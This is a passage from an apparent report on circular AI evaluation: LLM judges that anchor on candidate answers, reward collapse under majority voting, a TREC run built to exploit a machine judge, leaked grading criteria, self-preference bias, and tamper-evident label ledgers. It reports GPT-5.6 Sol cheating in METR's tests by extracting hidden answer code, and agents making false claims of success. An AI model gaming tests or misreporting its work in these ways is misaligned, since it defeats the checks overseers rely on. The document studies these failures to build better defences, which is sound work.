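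The judge goes wrong because it reads the candidate answer before giving its verdict. A language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so a tidy solution that ends in "42" makes the judge's own working more likely to end in 42. The verdict then reflects how plausible the answer looks, and training that rewards accepted answers favours mistakes that look right.

Asking the judge to recalculate the answer didn't help much, because it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the candidate was still in the prompt. Zhou explains the difference with a bound. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches will approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate, which here was about 7%. A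 rate of 71.9% means the candidate was influencing the judge's supposedly independent working.

Other judges had the same weakness. Zhou had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge the answers, and counted a wrong answer as approved only if all three accepted it. The share approved rose from 44% before self-play to 65% after it, averaged over three runs. As with NELL's components, agreement between judges adds little evidence when they make the same mistakes.

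The gap of 74 percentage points comes from an unusually hard setting. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning step by step when it answered, to keep its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the largest possible gap shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was about 9 points.

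Making the judge commit to an answer first works well here partly because the judge can solve most of these problems. On harder problems, its error rate would be higher and the bound would offer less protection. A judge that compares candidates with its own answer also still rewards agreement, so a mistake it makes consistently would pass every time.

### Better votes and earlier stopping

Tool verification gives more weight in the vote to answers that an external tool has confirmed. Suppose a confirmed answer counts double, and the tool confirms 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In the original example, the correct answer's weight becomes 40 × 1.8 = 72 and the wrong answer's becomes 45 × 1.2 = 54, so the correct answer wins. The method can fail if the tool's errors match the model's. For instance, if the model misreads a question and writes a program to check its answer, the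 program may contain the same misreading.

A team can also withhold the reward when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive label only when one answer is well ahead of the others. This matters especially with GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the answers gets the reward, GRPO weights each of them by √((1 − f) ÷ f). That weight is 2 when 20% agree and 0.5 when 80% agree, so each rewarded answer has a stronger effect on training when fewer answers agree.

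In the original example, a vote of 45% to 40% is too close, so the model would receive no positive label. But this protection would have to apply from the start, because after two updates the wrong answer leads by 77% to 17%. Wang and colleagues use a gentler method that makes updates more cautious when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Neither method can detect a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time.

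Early stopping keeps the version of the model from before the collapse, but it doesn't correct the wrong answers that version has already learned. Shafayat and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point with a small validation set that has correct labels. A fixed number of steps wouldn't work for every model. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout.

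He and colleagues use this variation to test whether a model is worth training further. Models that take longer to collapse under a majority-vote reward also tend to gain more from training with correct labels. The paper describes the test as needing no correct labels, but it defines collapse as the point where reward accuracy, which is measured against the true reward, falls below 1%. A team would therefore need at least some reference labels to run the test as defined.

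Preparing the model before reinforcement learning can help too. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on written-out reasoning for 43,500 maths problems, all with correct final answers. The model then improved under a majority-vote reward, and improved more if it had also trained on 52 billion tokens of maths text. Training on the solutions without the reasoning didn't produce the same gains. This method uses correct labels before the voting starts, which reduces but doesn't remove the need for them later.

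### Filtering tasks and grounding the reward

Filtering changes which tasks a model trains on, while grounding the reward means checking the model's answers against something outside it. If the model labels refund emails, a team could filter out messages too garbled for anyone to classify, and ground the reward by checking each label against a clerk's reading. The filter would make the task clearer, but it wouldn't show which label is right for any email.

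*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The reward for a prediction was based either on the program's true output or on agreement among 16 predictions. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

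| Filter | Reward for predictions | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the agreement reward worked nearly as well as a reward based on the true output. Without the filter, the Python model collapsed under both rewards. The model had begun inventing programs whose output varied from run to run, so even the "true" output was no longer a reliable label. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the choice of reward.

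That conclusion is too broad. In the artificial language, the reward based on true outputs prevented a collapse without any filter, although the model didn't clearly improve. The filter also uses outside information, because it runs each program. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO problems, which are competition problems with known answers. Most of them would presumably pass a test for clear answers, yet the model still collapsed. Filtering may have been enough here because the tasks were simpler, or because the runs lasted at most 700 steps.

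The experiment better supports the narrower point that a system which invents its own tasks needs a strict filter. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 16 to 44 percentage points. Accuracy on separate Python output problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but it fell to 0.4% when they let through 40%. Even then, the score on a broader test that included other kinds of coding problems was slightly above its starting level, so a team that watched only that test would have missed the collapse.

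## When the grader is also part of the system

The evaluation in Zhou's self-play run was circular because the model was trained on the same verdicts used to grade it. Evaluation can also be circular without any training, if the judge that grades a system is also part of that system.

Suppose the refund company adds a judge, a second language model that checks the labeller's 2,500 positive labels. It approves 1,680 of the 1,750 correct labels (96%) and 150 of the 750 wrong ones (20%). Its approvals put raw precision at 1,830 ÷ 2,500, or 73%, close to the true 70%. The engineers then use the judge as the gate and promote only the labels it approves. Promoted precision is 1,680 ÷ 1,830, or 92%, a real improvement. But if they ask the same judge to grade the promoted labels, it approves all of them and measured precision is 100%, because the only errors left are the 150 it can't detect.

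### The argument for machine grading

The case for replacing human graders with a language model usually runs like this:

1. A good grader ranks systems as human assessors would.
2. On a set of existing systems, the judge's ranking was close to that of the assessors.
3. Future systems will resemble the existing ones in whatever affects the judge's errors.
4. The judge will therefore rank future systems much as human assessors would.

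People seldom state premise 3, and it fails when a new system contains the judge. Such a system has already discarded the outputs the judge marks down and kept those it wrongly approves, so the judge's errors favour it over other systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists this recurring problem as "Old Systems", because researchers test judges on past systems before using them on future ones.

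### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

The best evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems. In one 2024 task, 19 teams searched about 113.5 million passages for answers to 301 queries from Bing's logs and submitted a total of 77 sets of ranked results, known as runs. The scale for grading passages ran from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing an answer).

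NIST's assessors graded passages entirely by hand for only 27 of the queries. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that gives the language model GPT-4o similar instructions, graded passages for all 301. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared the two sets of grades on the 27 shared queries in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*.

Each run's score was its nDCG, which is higher when better passages come first. In a common version, the program divides each passage's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the total for the best possible order. If the only three passages have grades 3, 0 and 2 in that order, the total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give 4.26, so the score is 0.94.

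The researchers then ranked the runs by their human-graded scores and again by their UMBRELA-graded scores, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. For scores on the top 20 passages, τ was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair of runs in 18. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole runs perform.

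That conclusion is about averages over many queries. On single queries, the average τ was only 0.55. UMBRELA also graded more generously than the assessors, giving a 0 to 108 of about 330 passages per query, while they gave a 0 to 172. Generous grades do little harm to a ranking if they raise every run's score equally, but they would distort an estimate of precision. A labelling team that counted every grade above 0 as positive would get about 225 positives per query from UMBRELA and 157 from the assessors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* cites research on chat systems in which machine and human rankings of the systems matched perfectly, although agreement on individual labels was between 0.12 and 0.61.

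Some of the disagreement may be ordinary human variation. Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't afford to have a second assessor grade the same queries, so they don't know how often two people would have disagreed. In a few cases they thought UMBRELA was right and the assessor wrong.

### A run built to exploit the judge

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected the conclusion, partly because of a run that the WaterlooClarke team had designed to do well under machine grading. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs, and the team ordered its results mainly by those comparisons. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors'.

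The team used the same underlying model as UMBRELA but a different prompt, so an approximate copy of the judge was enough to produce the effect. One run on 27 queries can't show how large the effect usually is, and Clarke and Dietz point out that the published comparison has no error bars.

The same team's other run shows how a judge can help. The team had a language model re-rank the passages in the organisers' baseline run. This raised the baseline's position under both human and machine grading, from 9th to 4th with human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA.

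### Re-ranking every run with UMBRELA

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone adopted the judge. They sorted the passages in every run by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties, and again compared the human and machine rankings of the runs. The table gives Kendall's τ for the runs that the assessors ranked highest.

| Runs compared | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
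|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently rose from about 8% to 18%. Twelve runs now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which would suggest almost perfect search results, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors' grades.

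The inflated scores are the clearest sign of circularity. Sorting a run's passages by the same grades later used to score the run puts them in the best possible order by definition, so the run can lose points only for good passages its original search missed.

The negative figure for the top five is much weaker evidence. Five runs make only ten pairs, and a τ of −0.40 means seven of those pairs were in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings of five runs would give a τ at least that low about 24% of the time. We also have no top-five figure from before the re-ranking, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was already there. UMBRELA was already unreliable among the top 20 in the original data, and re-ranking lowered τ for the top 20 by only 0.07.

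Even the fall from 0.84 to 0.63 may have more than one cause. Sorting every run by the same grades probably makes the runs more alike, and with only 27 queries, chance can easily reverse small differences between them. A useful control would be to re-rank all the runs with an equally good tool unrelated to UMBRELA. If τ fell just as far, similarity between the runs would explain the drop better than circularity.

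Re-ranking with UMBRELA also raised scores consistently across the runs under human grading, and Clarke and Dietz accept that developers have good reason to re-rank this way. The refund company likewise had good reason to use its judge, which raised promoted precision from 70% to 92%. It should keep the judge as a gate and measure the result another way.

### Co-adaptation

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes how this could spread through a whole field. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on systems that don't contain it. Developers then find that adding the judge improves their systems, and many adopt it. The judge is now grading systems that share its signal, so its scores increasingly reflect how well a system matches the judge. Companies and researchers choose worse systems based on those scores. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral, and it can happen without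 anyone cheating. In the terms used earlier, it is largely causal Goodhart, because developers' response to the measure changes its relationship to the goal.

Dietz compares it to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was a perfect search engine.

She gives four conditions for trusting a judge's scores:

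1. **Independence.** The judge and the system share no model family, prompts or training signals.
2. **Narrow questions.** The judge checks specific points that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
3. **Material that a language model can't guess.** People write the answers or criteria behind the grades, and a model can't reproduce them from the query.
4. **Repeated human checks.** In each round of evaluation, people grade fresh material from current systems.

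The people who run an evaluation can arrange the last three conditions, but independence also depends on what developers put into their systems. If the developers don't disclose that they used the judge, the organisers may not know that it isn't independent.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, goes further and claims that developers can build every evaluator-side safeguard into their systems, while human judgment stays outside. Both claims are too strong. Developers can copy a panel of judges, but they can't copy hidden labels that they have neither seen nor predicted. They can also bring human judgment into the system by training a reward model to imitate it. But they can't include a judgment that nobody has made yet, which is a good reason to collect new human labels in each round.

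So far, the spiral is a prediction supported by a simulation, and nobody has measured it across several years of systems. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, have built a service that could measure it by comparing judges with fresh human labels from successive evaluations. In their first results, rankings made with UMBRELA's prompt correlated with the official rankings in a 2025 TREC task at a τ of about 0.5. This doesn't show a decline from 0.89, because these judges graded written answers instead of passages and used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 instead of GPT-4o.

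The results show that a judge that agrees with people on one task may agree with them less on another. When assessing the credibility of news articles, two language-model judges reached τ values of 0.40 and 0.43, while a simple formula based on keywords and length reached 0.53.

### Access to evaluation secrets

Hidden criteria no longer protect an evaluation once they are revealed. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a system gains when this happens. The researchers' system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. An automatic grader checks whether each citation supports its sentence and whether the report contains certain key facts, called nuggets. NIST's assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each of 19 report topics without help from a language model.

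Crucible normally generates its own list of nuggets and looks for sentences that cover them. The researchers gave it two kinds of inside information:

- **The grader's prompts.** Crucible used these to discard sentences whose citations would fail the check. Measured citation support rose by 18% to 20%. A similar filter for nuggets made reports denser, but it generally reduced the number of nuggets covered, because it could only remove sentences.
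- **The assessors' nuggets.** With the exact list in place of its own, Crucible covered 44% to 59% more of them.

With both, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. The researchers don't believe these scores represent real achievements, but they checked this directly on only one topic, reading one report from the ordinary system and one from the version with inside information. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, and one found the second report's citations more faithful.

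Giving a system the exact list of nuggets is an extreme case, like giving a student the exam paper. The student can answer those questions, but the mark no longer indicates how much of the rest of the course they know. A milder version can arise by accident, as when Crucible sometimes generated an assessor's nugget without being given it, such as the amount a court ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. The researchers expect more overlap when evaluators use a language model to draft the nuggets and people only filter them.

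Early results from TREC 2025 suggest that circular grading can also hide differences between systems. In one task, filtering citations with the grader's own check raised machine-graded citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people graded the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a team relying on the machine's scores would have had little basis for choosing between the methods.

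A labelling team can leak its criteria in the same way. If engineers paste the auditors' guidelines into the labeller's prompt, the labels may well improve. But pasting in the auditors' answers for particular emails will raise precision on those emails without indicating anything about precision on the others.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Independence also fails when one model both writes the answers and judges them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

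self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If the others rank an answer 5th on average and its author ranks it 3rd, self-preference is +2. This compares rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't score higher just for writing better answers. Self-preference averaged +1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models ranked their own answers too high by this measure. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was +0.53 to +0.62. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect on the medical questions by 0.09 places, so the models weren't just rewarding a familiar name.

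The comparison is with other models, not doctors, so a model that ranks its own answer higher may be repeating a medical mistake, or it may be right when the others are wrong. Random error is unlikely to explain the bias, because it would lower strong answers as well as raise weak ones, and the bias was positive for every model.

Precise criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether code would pass particular tests, so a computer could check each verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass failing code if it had written the code itself. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1, meaning no self-preference, for a few models. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio may be high because it rarely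 misses other models' mistakes but misreads a problem the same way when writing code and when judging it.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with less objective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. That shift was measured against a majority vote of five models, which is weaker evidence than the code tests. In a separate test of instruction-following, a panel of judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

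Other research suggests that much apparent self-preference comes from something other than bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often favour their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own answer even though it is worse, was most persistent when the judge was bad at the task. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this further by replacing a judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for both about equally often, the explanation is that it judges that question poorly rather than that it favours itself.

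On one set of general questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance after this correction. The researchers used older models than Ansari and colleagues did, so the correction may have a smaller or larger effect on current models.

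The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own family of models, the team should choose a judge from another family. If the judge can't do the task, it will also accept other models' mistakes, and the team needs a more capable judge or a person. Longer reasoning by the judge isn't a dependable fix. It reduced harmful self-preference in the 2025 experiments, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it helps, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on the instruction-following test.

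### A model that rates its own share of the work

The same difficulty would arise if an AI company used its own model to measure how much of the company's research the model leads. Suppose the company asks the model to rate a list of projects and, by its ratings, the share was 1% in one month and 25% six months later.

Both estimates could be right, and they would be fully circular only if the company also trained or selected the model to raise the share. But the model may be wrong about its own role, for example about what counts as leading a project. If it overrated its role equally both times, that bias alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 25%. The rise would be harder to interpret if the company had updated the model between the two estimates, or if the ratings relied on project records that the model increasingly wrote itself.

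The company could test the ratings by asking people outside the projects to rate a random sample of the work. They shouldn't see the model's ratings first, because people who see a machine's label tend to agree with it.

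## What the ledger must record and who may change it

Fresh human labels help only if nobody can choose afterwards which of them to count. A spreadsheet that keeps only the latest label for each email doesn't prevent this, because overwriting a cell erases the earlier value. In an append-only ledger, every change adds a new entry and the old one stays.

### One entry, field by field

The table shows the entry that the refund company would add after a clerk found that the labeller was wrong about email 4,817.

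| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Email 4,817 | Links the entry to one email on a fixed list |
| Proposed label | Positive | Could also be "negative" or "abstain" |
| Stated probability | 0.93 | Preserves the labeller's confidence from before the audit |
| Versions | Labeller 12, gate 5, definition 3 | Identifies the software and rules in force |
| Time | 12 March, 10:40 | Puts the entries in order |
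| Status | Overturned | Gives the label's standing after this change |
| Audit probability | 0.2 | Gives the chance that this email had of entering the audit sample |
| Reference label and author | Negative, clerk 7 | Lets readers check who supplied the reference label |
| Reason for change | Asks how refunds work but doesn't request one | Lets a second clerk check the decision |

The ledger also needs entries for negative labels and for abstentions, where the labeller declines to give a label. Without them, a reader can't tell from the ledger whether the labeller has become more cautious.

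*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar format for recording a language model's history from training to use. Each entry lists the event, the time, the person or program responsible, and the model and dataset versions. Human decisions such as approvals and waivers get their own entries, with an owner and a rationale. A label ledger should record new thresholds and definitions the same way, since one decision can affect thousands of labels. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for coordinating clinical work, likewise ties each entry to the policy versions in force at the time.

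### Changes of status

| Current status | Allowed next status | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proposed | Labeller |
| Proposed | Promoted | Gate |
| Promoted | Proposed (demotion) | Gate |
| Proposed, promoted or withdrawn | Audited | Auditor |
| Audited | Confirmed or overturned | Auditor |
| Confirmed or overturned | The other of the two, on new evidence | Auditor |
| Promoted, confirmed or overturned | Withdrawn | Labelling team |

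No status allows deletion. A label is in use if the gate has promoted it and no later entry has demoted or withdrawn it.

The auditor records "audited" when drawing an email for the sample, before anyone reads it. If the auditor made the entry only with the result, someone could discard an inconvenient result and claim the email was never in the sample. Withdrawn labels can still be audited, so a team can't avoid scrutiny by withdrawing doubtful labels the day before an audit.

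The company should calculate promoted precision over every label the gate has ever promoted, and keep counting errors after it withdraws them. It can also publish the precision of the labels still in use, under a different name. If a clerk confirms a label the gate had held back, the company can use it but should count it as the clerk's label, not the gate's.

A confirmation applies only to the exact label the clerk checked. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in publishing, where an editor approves a claim, somebody then changes its meaning, and the approval still appears beside the new wording. The paper's protocol requires fresh approval for a changed version. Similarly, if a new version of the labeller changes the answer for email 4,817, the new answer starts as "proposed".

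### Fixing the list of items

Before the labeller processes any emails, the company should list all the eligible ones, such as every email that reached its support address in February. If engineers later drop 500 difficult emails, the ledger will hold results for only 9,500 of the 10,000 listed. There can be good reasons to exclude an email, such as a corrupted file, but each exclusion needs its own entry stating the reason.

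The company should also decide in advance how to merge duplicates. A simple rule would count each group of nearly identical emails once, so that 1,000 copies of an easy request can't raise precision. But a team can also abuse merging by applying it only to errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong promoted labels belong to copies of one advertisement. Merging only those copies would leave 11 errors and raise promoted precision from 95% to 950 ÷ 961, or 98.9%. The merging program should therefore run before labelling and apply the same rule to every email. The ledger should also keep the individual entries, because wrongly refusing a customer a refund does the same harm however many similar emails there were.

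### Disputed entries

Clerks may disagree about an email, or be unable to tell what the customer wanted because an attachment is missing. Suppose an audit of 200 promoted labels finds 170 correct, 10 wrong and 20 disputed. Promoted precision is 85% if disputed labels count as wrong, 94.4% if the company discards them, and 95% if they count as correct.

The choice can matter far more than this. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

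| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR already had a rule of counting such attempts as failures, so it didn't pick the rule to suit the result. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

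A labelling team can likewise choose its main rule before the audit, then publish the number of disputed labels and the results under the other rules. It must also keep ordinary failures out of the disputed category. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes software for checking the work of AI agents, reports that this problem occurred in its own tests. The checkers marked 84 of 233 deliberately altered test cases "not judged", which removed them from the denominator, and the success rate on the remaining cases looked perfect. Under the corrected rule, a checker may decline to judge only if someone called it incorrectly or its own reference files are missing or unreadable. An empty or garbled answer from the agent must still be judged. By the same reasoning, a labeller that returns nonsense for a readable email has failed, but an email lost from the company's archive is impossible to judge.

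Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, keep the original score and record any doubts beside it. They rechecked 84 passing results by AI agents on professional tasks. A result cleared their checks if the original grader reproduced it, the answer came from traceable work, the agent hadn't made a seriously false claim of success, and repeated runs gave similar scores. Nineteen of the 84 (23%) met all four conditions. Results that nobody could recheck were counted as failing the checks, so the share of correct results may be higher.

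### Which rule exposes which move

The table covers the five moves on the 10,000 emails and several other ways of inflating precision.

| Move | Field or rule that exposes it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the gate | Gate version, and an entry for every label held back | Whether the lost labels mattered to users |
| Propose fewer labels | Entries for negatives and abstentions | Missed requests, until clerks read some of them |
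| Add near-copies | Fixed item list and merging rule | Copies with heavily altered wording |
| Delete known errors | No deletion, and withdrawn errors still count | Errors that nobody has found |
| Loosen the definition | Definition version, with its owner and date | Clerks who gradually apply the same words more leniently |
| Discard disputed labels | "Audited" status recorded before the result | Which side of the dispute is right |
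| Report the best of many versions | Labeller and gate versions for every test | Tests run outside the ledger |
| Change a label after the audit | Time of each entry, with the old label kept | Secret access to the answer beforehand |
| Grade with the gate's own judge | Author of the reference label | A clerk who copies that judge's answer |

The first two moves remain possible, and may even be sensible, but a reader can now see when they happened.

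### Hash chains and commitments

All these rules fail if someone can secretly rewrite the ledger. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, makes rewriting easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. With a hash function such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

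Here are three entries about email 4,817, with invented four-character hashes. Real SHA-256 hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: positive, probability 0.93 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 4 March: promoted by gate 5 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 12 March: overturned by clerk 7 | 7be0 | d952 |

The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's number, its content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an engineer later changes the confidence in entry 1 from 0.93 to 0.53 to make the labeller look less overconfident. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 5e13, which no longer matches the a41c stored in entry 2. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tool for recording how analysts produce results from data, uses this method and needs only a single file and a program that recalculates the hashes.

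The engineer could also recalculate all three hashes, which would make the altered chain consistent again. To catch this, someone outside the engineer's control must already hold the final hash, d952. For example, an external accountant could receive the latest hash and the number of entries every evening. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI-generated genetic sequences, gives another reason to keep an outside copy. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, so checking the chain alone would not reveal the deletion. The outside copy does not protect entries added since the accountant last received a hash.

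The labeller can also commit to an answer without revealing it to the clerk:

1. The labeller's software combines the email number, label and probability with a long random number, and computes the hash.
2. The ledger stores that hash, and the accountant receives the chain's latest hash.
3. The clerk reads the email and records a reference label.
4. The software reveals the original label, probability and random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them.

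Without the random number, a clerk could work out the label by hashing every likely combination of label and probability. The ledger must accept only one commitment per email from each labeller version, and a label the team refuses to reveal must count as wrong. Otherwise the team could reveal only the labels that turned out to be right.

Researchers can commit to rules as well as answers. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a study in which researchers logged hashes of their criteria and code before the relevant data existed. They later corrected one of their interpretations and recorded the correction in the same log.

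### What a valid chain proves

If the outside copy is genuine, a matching chain proves that the entries existed by the time the accountant received the hash, that they were added in the order shown, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that a label is correct, that the ledger is complete, or that the clerk worked independently. For example, the team could run the labeller twenty times in private and commit only the answer it preferred.

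In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on the records that AI agents' software keeps of the agents' work. They gave one program a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, the program left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times because the records were already false when the program wrote them.

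An accurate record can also describe a poor measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports experiments whose records had no apparent defects but whose measurements failed a reliability test the researchers had set in advance. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns against merging separate proofs into one "audit score". Likewise, a label ledger should separately report whether the chain is intact, whether every listed email has an entry, and how many labels the auditors found correct.

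### A research ledger for trading rules

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working system that combines many of these rules. A language model proposes trading rules, and ordinary software tests them on past market data. Some trading rules will do well by luck, as with choosing among many gates.

Before the first test, the system fixes and hashes the data periods, the costs, the number of trials and the conditions for passing. Any later change starts a new campaign. The system refuses duplicate and near-duplicate proposals, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. It records every proposal, refusal, crash and result in a hash-chained ledger. It tests rules on one period, checks a shortlist on a second, and keeps a third for a single final test. It writes a receipt before opening the third period's data, so nobody can repeat the test even if the program then crashes.

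In one campaign, the language model's thirteenth run produced a rule for trading options on QQQ, a US share fund. The table gives the rule's Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to how much returns vary.

| Stage | Sharpe ratio | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 2.94 | 221 |
| Second period | 3.34 | 43 |
| Final test | 0.26 | 72 |

The rule still made a small profit and passed eight of the nine final conditions, but the system rejected it because a rule had to pass all nine. The test on unused data revealed the weakness, and the ledger was there to prevent anyone from quietly trying again. A labelling team could likewise keep a batch of emails unopened until it has chosen its final gate, then use the batch once to test that gate.

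The campaign's record-keeping also had a fault. The team had saved the rule's exact specification in a temporary location, and it was missing by the time of the final test. Zhang reconstructed it and checked that it reproduced the first period's Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. A hash can confirm that a recovered document is the right one, but the document can't be rebuilt from its hash, so a ledger also needs reliable storage for whatever its hashes refer to.

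Other mistakes got past the system's first checks. One rule passed because it used trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict. Zhang is reporting on a system he built, and the full campaign records are available only on request. His account shows that the design can work in practice, but no independent team has yet measured how often it prevents false findings.

### A permanent record of cheap ratings

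ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, where users can rate them. Its rating system has two of the protections described above. Revoking a rating marks it as revoked but leaves the original on record, and the software stops owners from rating their own agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026 and concluded that they were not a reliable guide to an agent's quality.

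An owner could get around the ban on self-rating by opening a new account. Even if scores had been capped at 100, a typical agent would have needed only one extra top rating to raise its average to 90. Adding a rating cost a median of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but because the system didn't limit scores, a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

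On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came without proof of payment or a link to a completed task. Xiong and colleagues also looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. After they removed these groups' ratings, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. Shared funding is indirect evidence, because unrelated people can also get their first money from one source. The conclusion that fake ratings are cheap doesn't depend on it.

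The standard's designers expected other services to filter reviewers before calculating a score, but those services had not yet appeared. In a label ledger, the weak point would be whoever wrote the reference label. An entry such as "Clerk 7" is useful only if the company has checked who that is, gives each person one account, and can show that the clerk opened the email.

### Separate write access

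The labeller should be able to add only proposals, the gate only promotions and demotions, and the auditor only audit draws, reference labels and results. The company can enforce this by giving each a separate database account, with no account allowed to edit or delete entries. An administrator might still be able to override these limits, which is another reason to send the latest hash outside the company.

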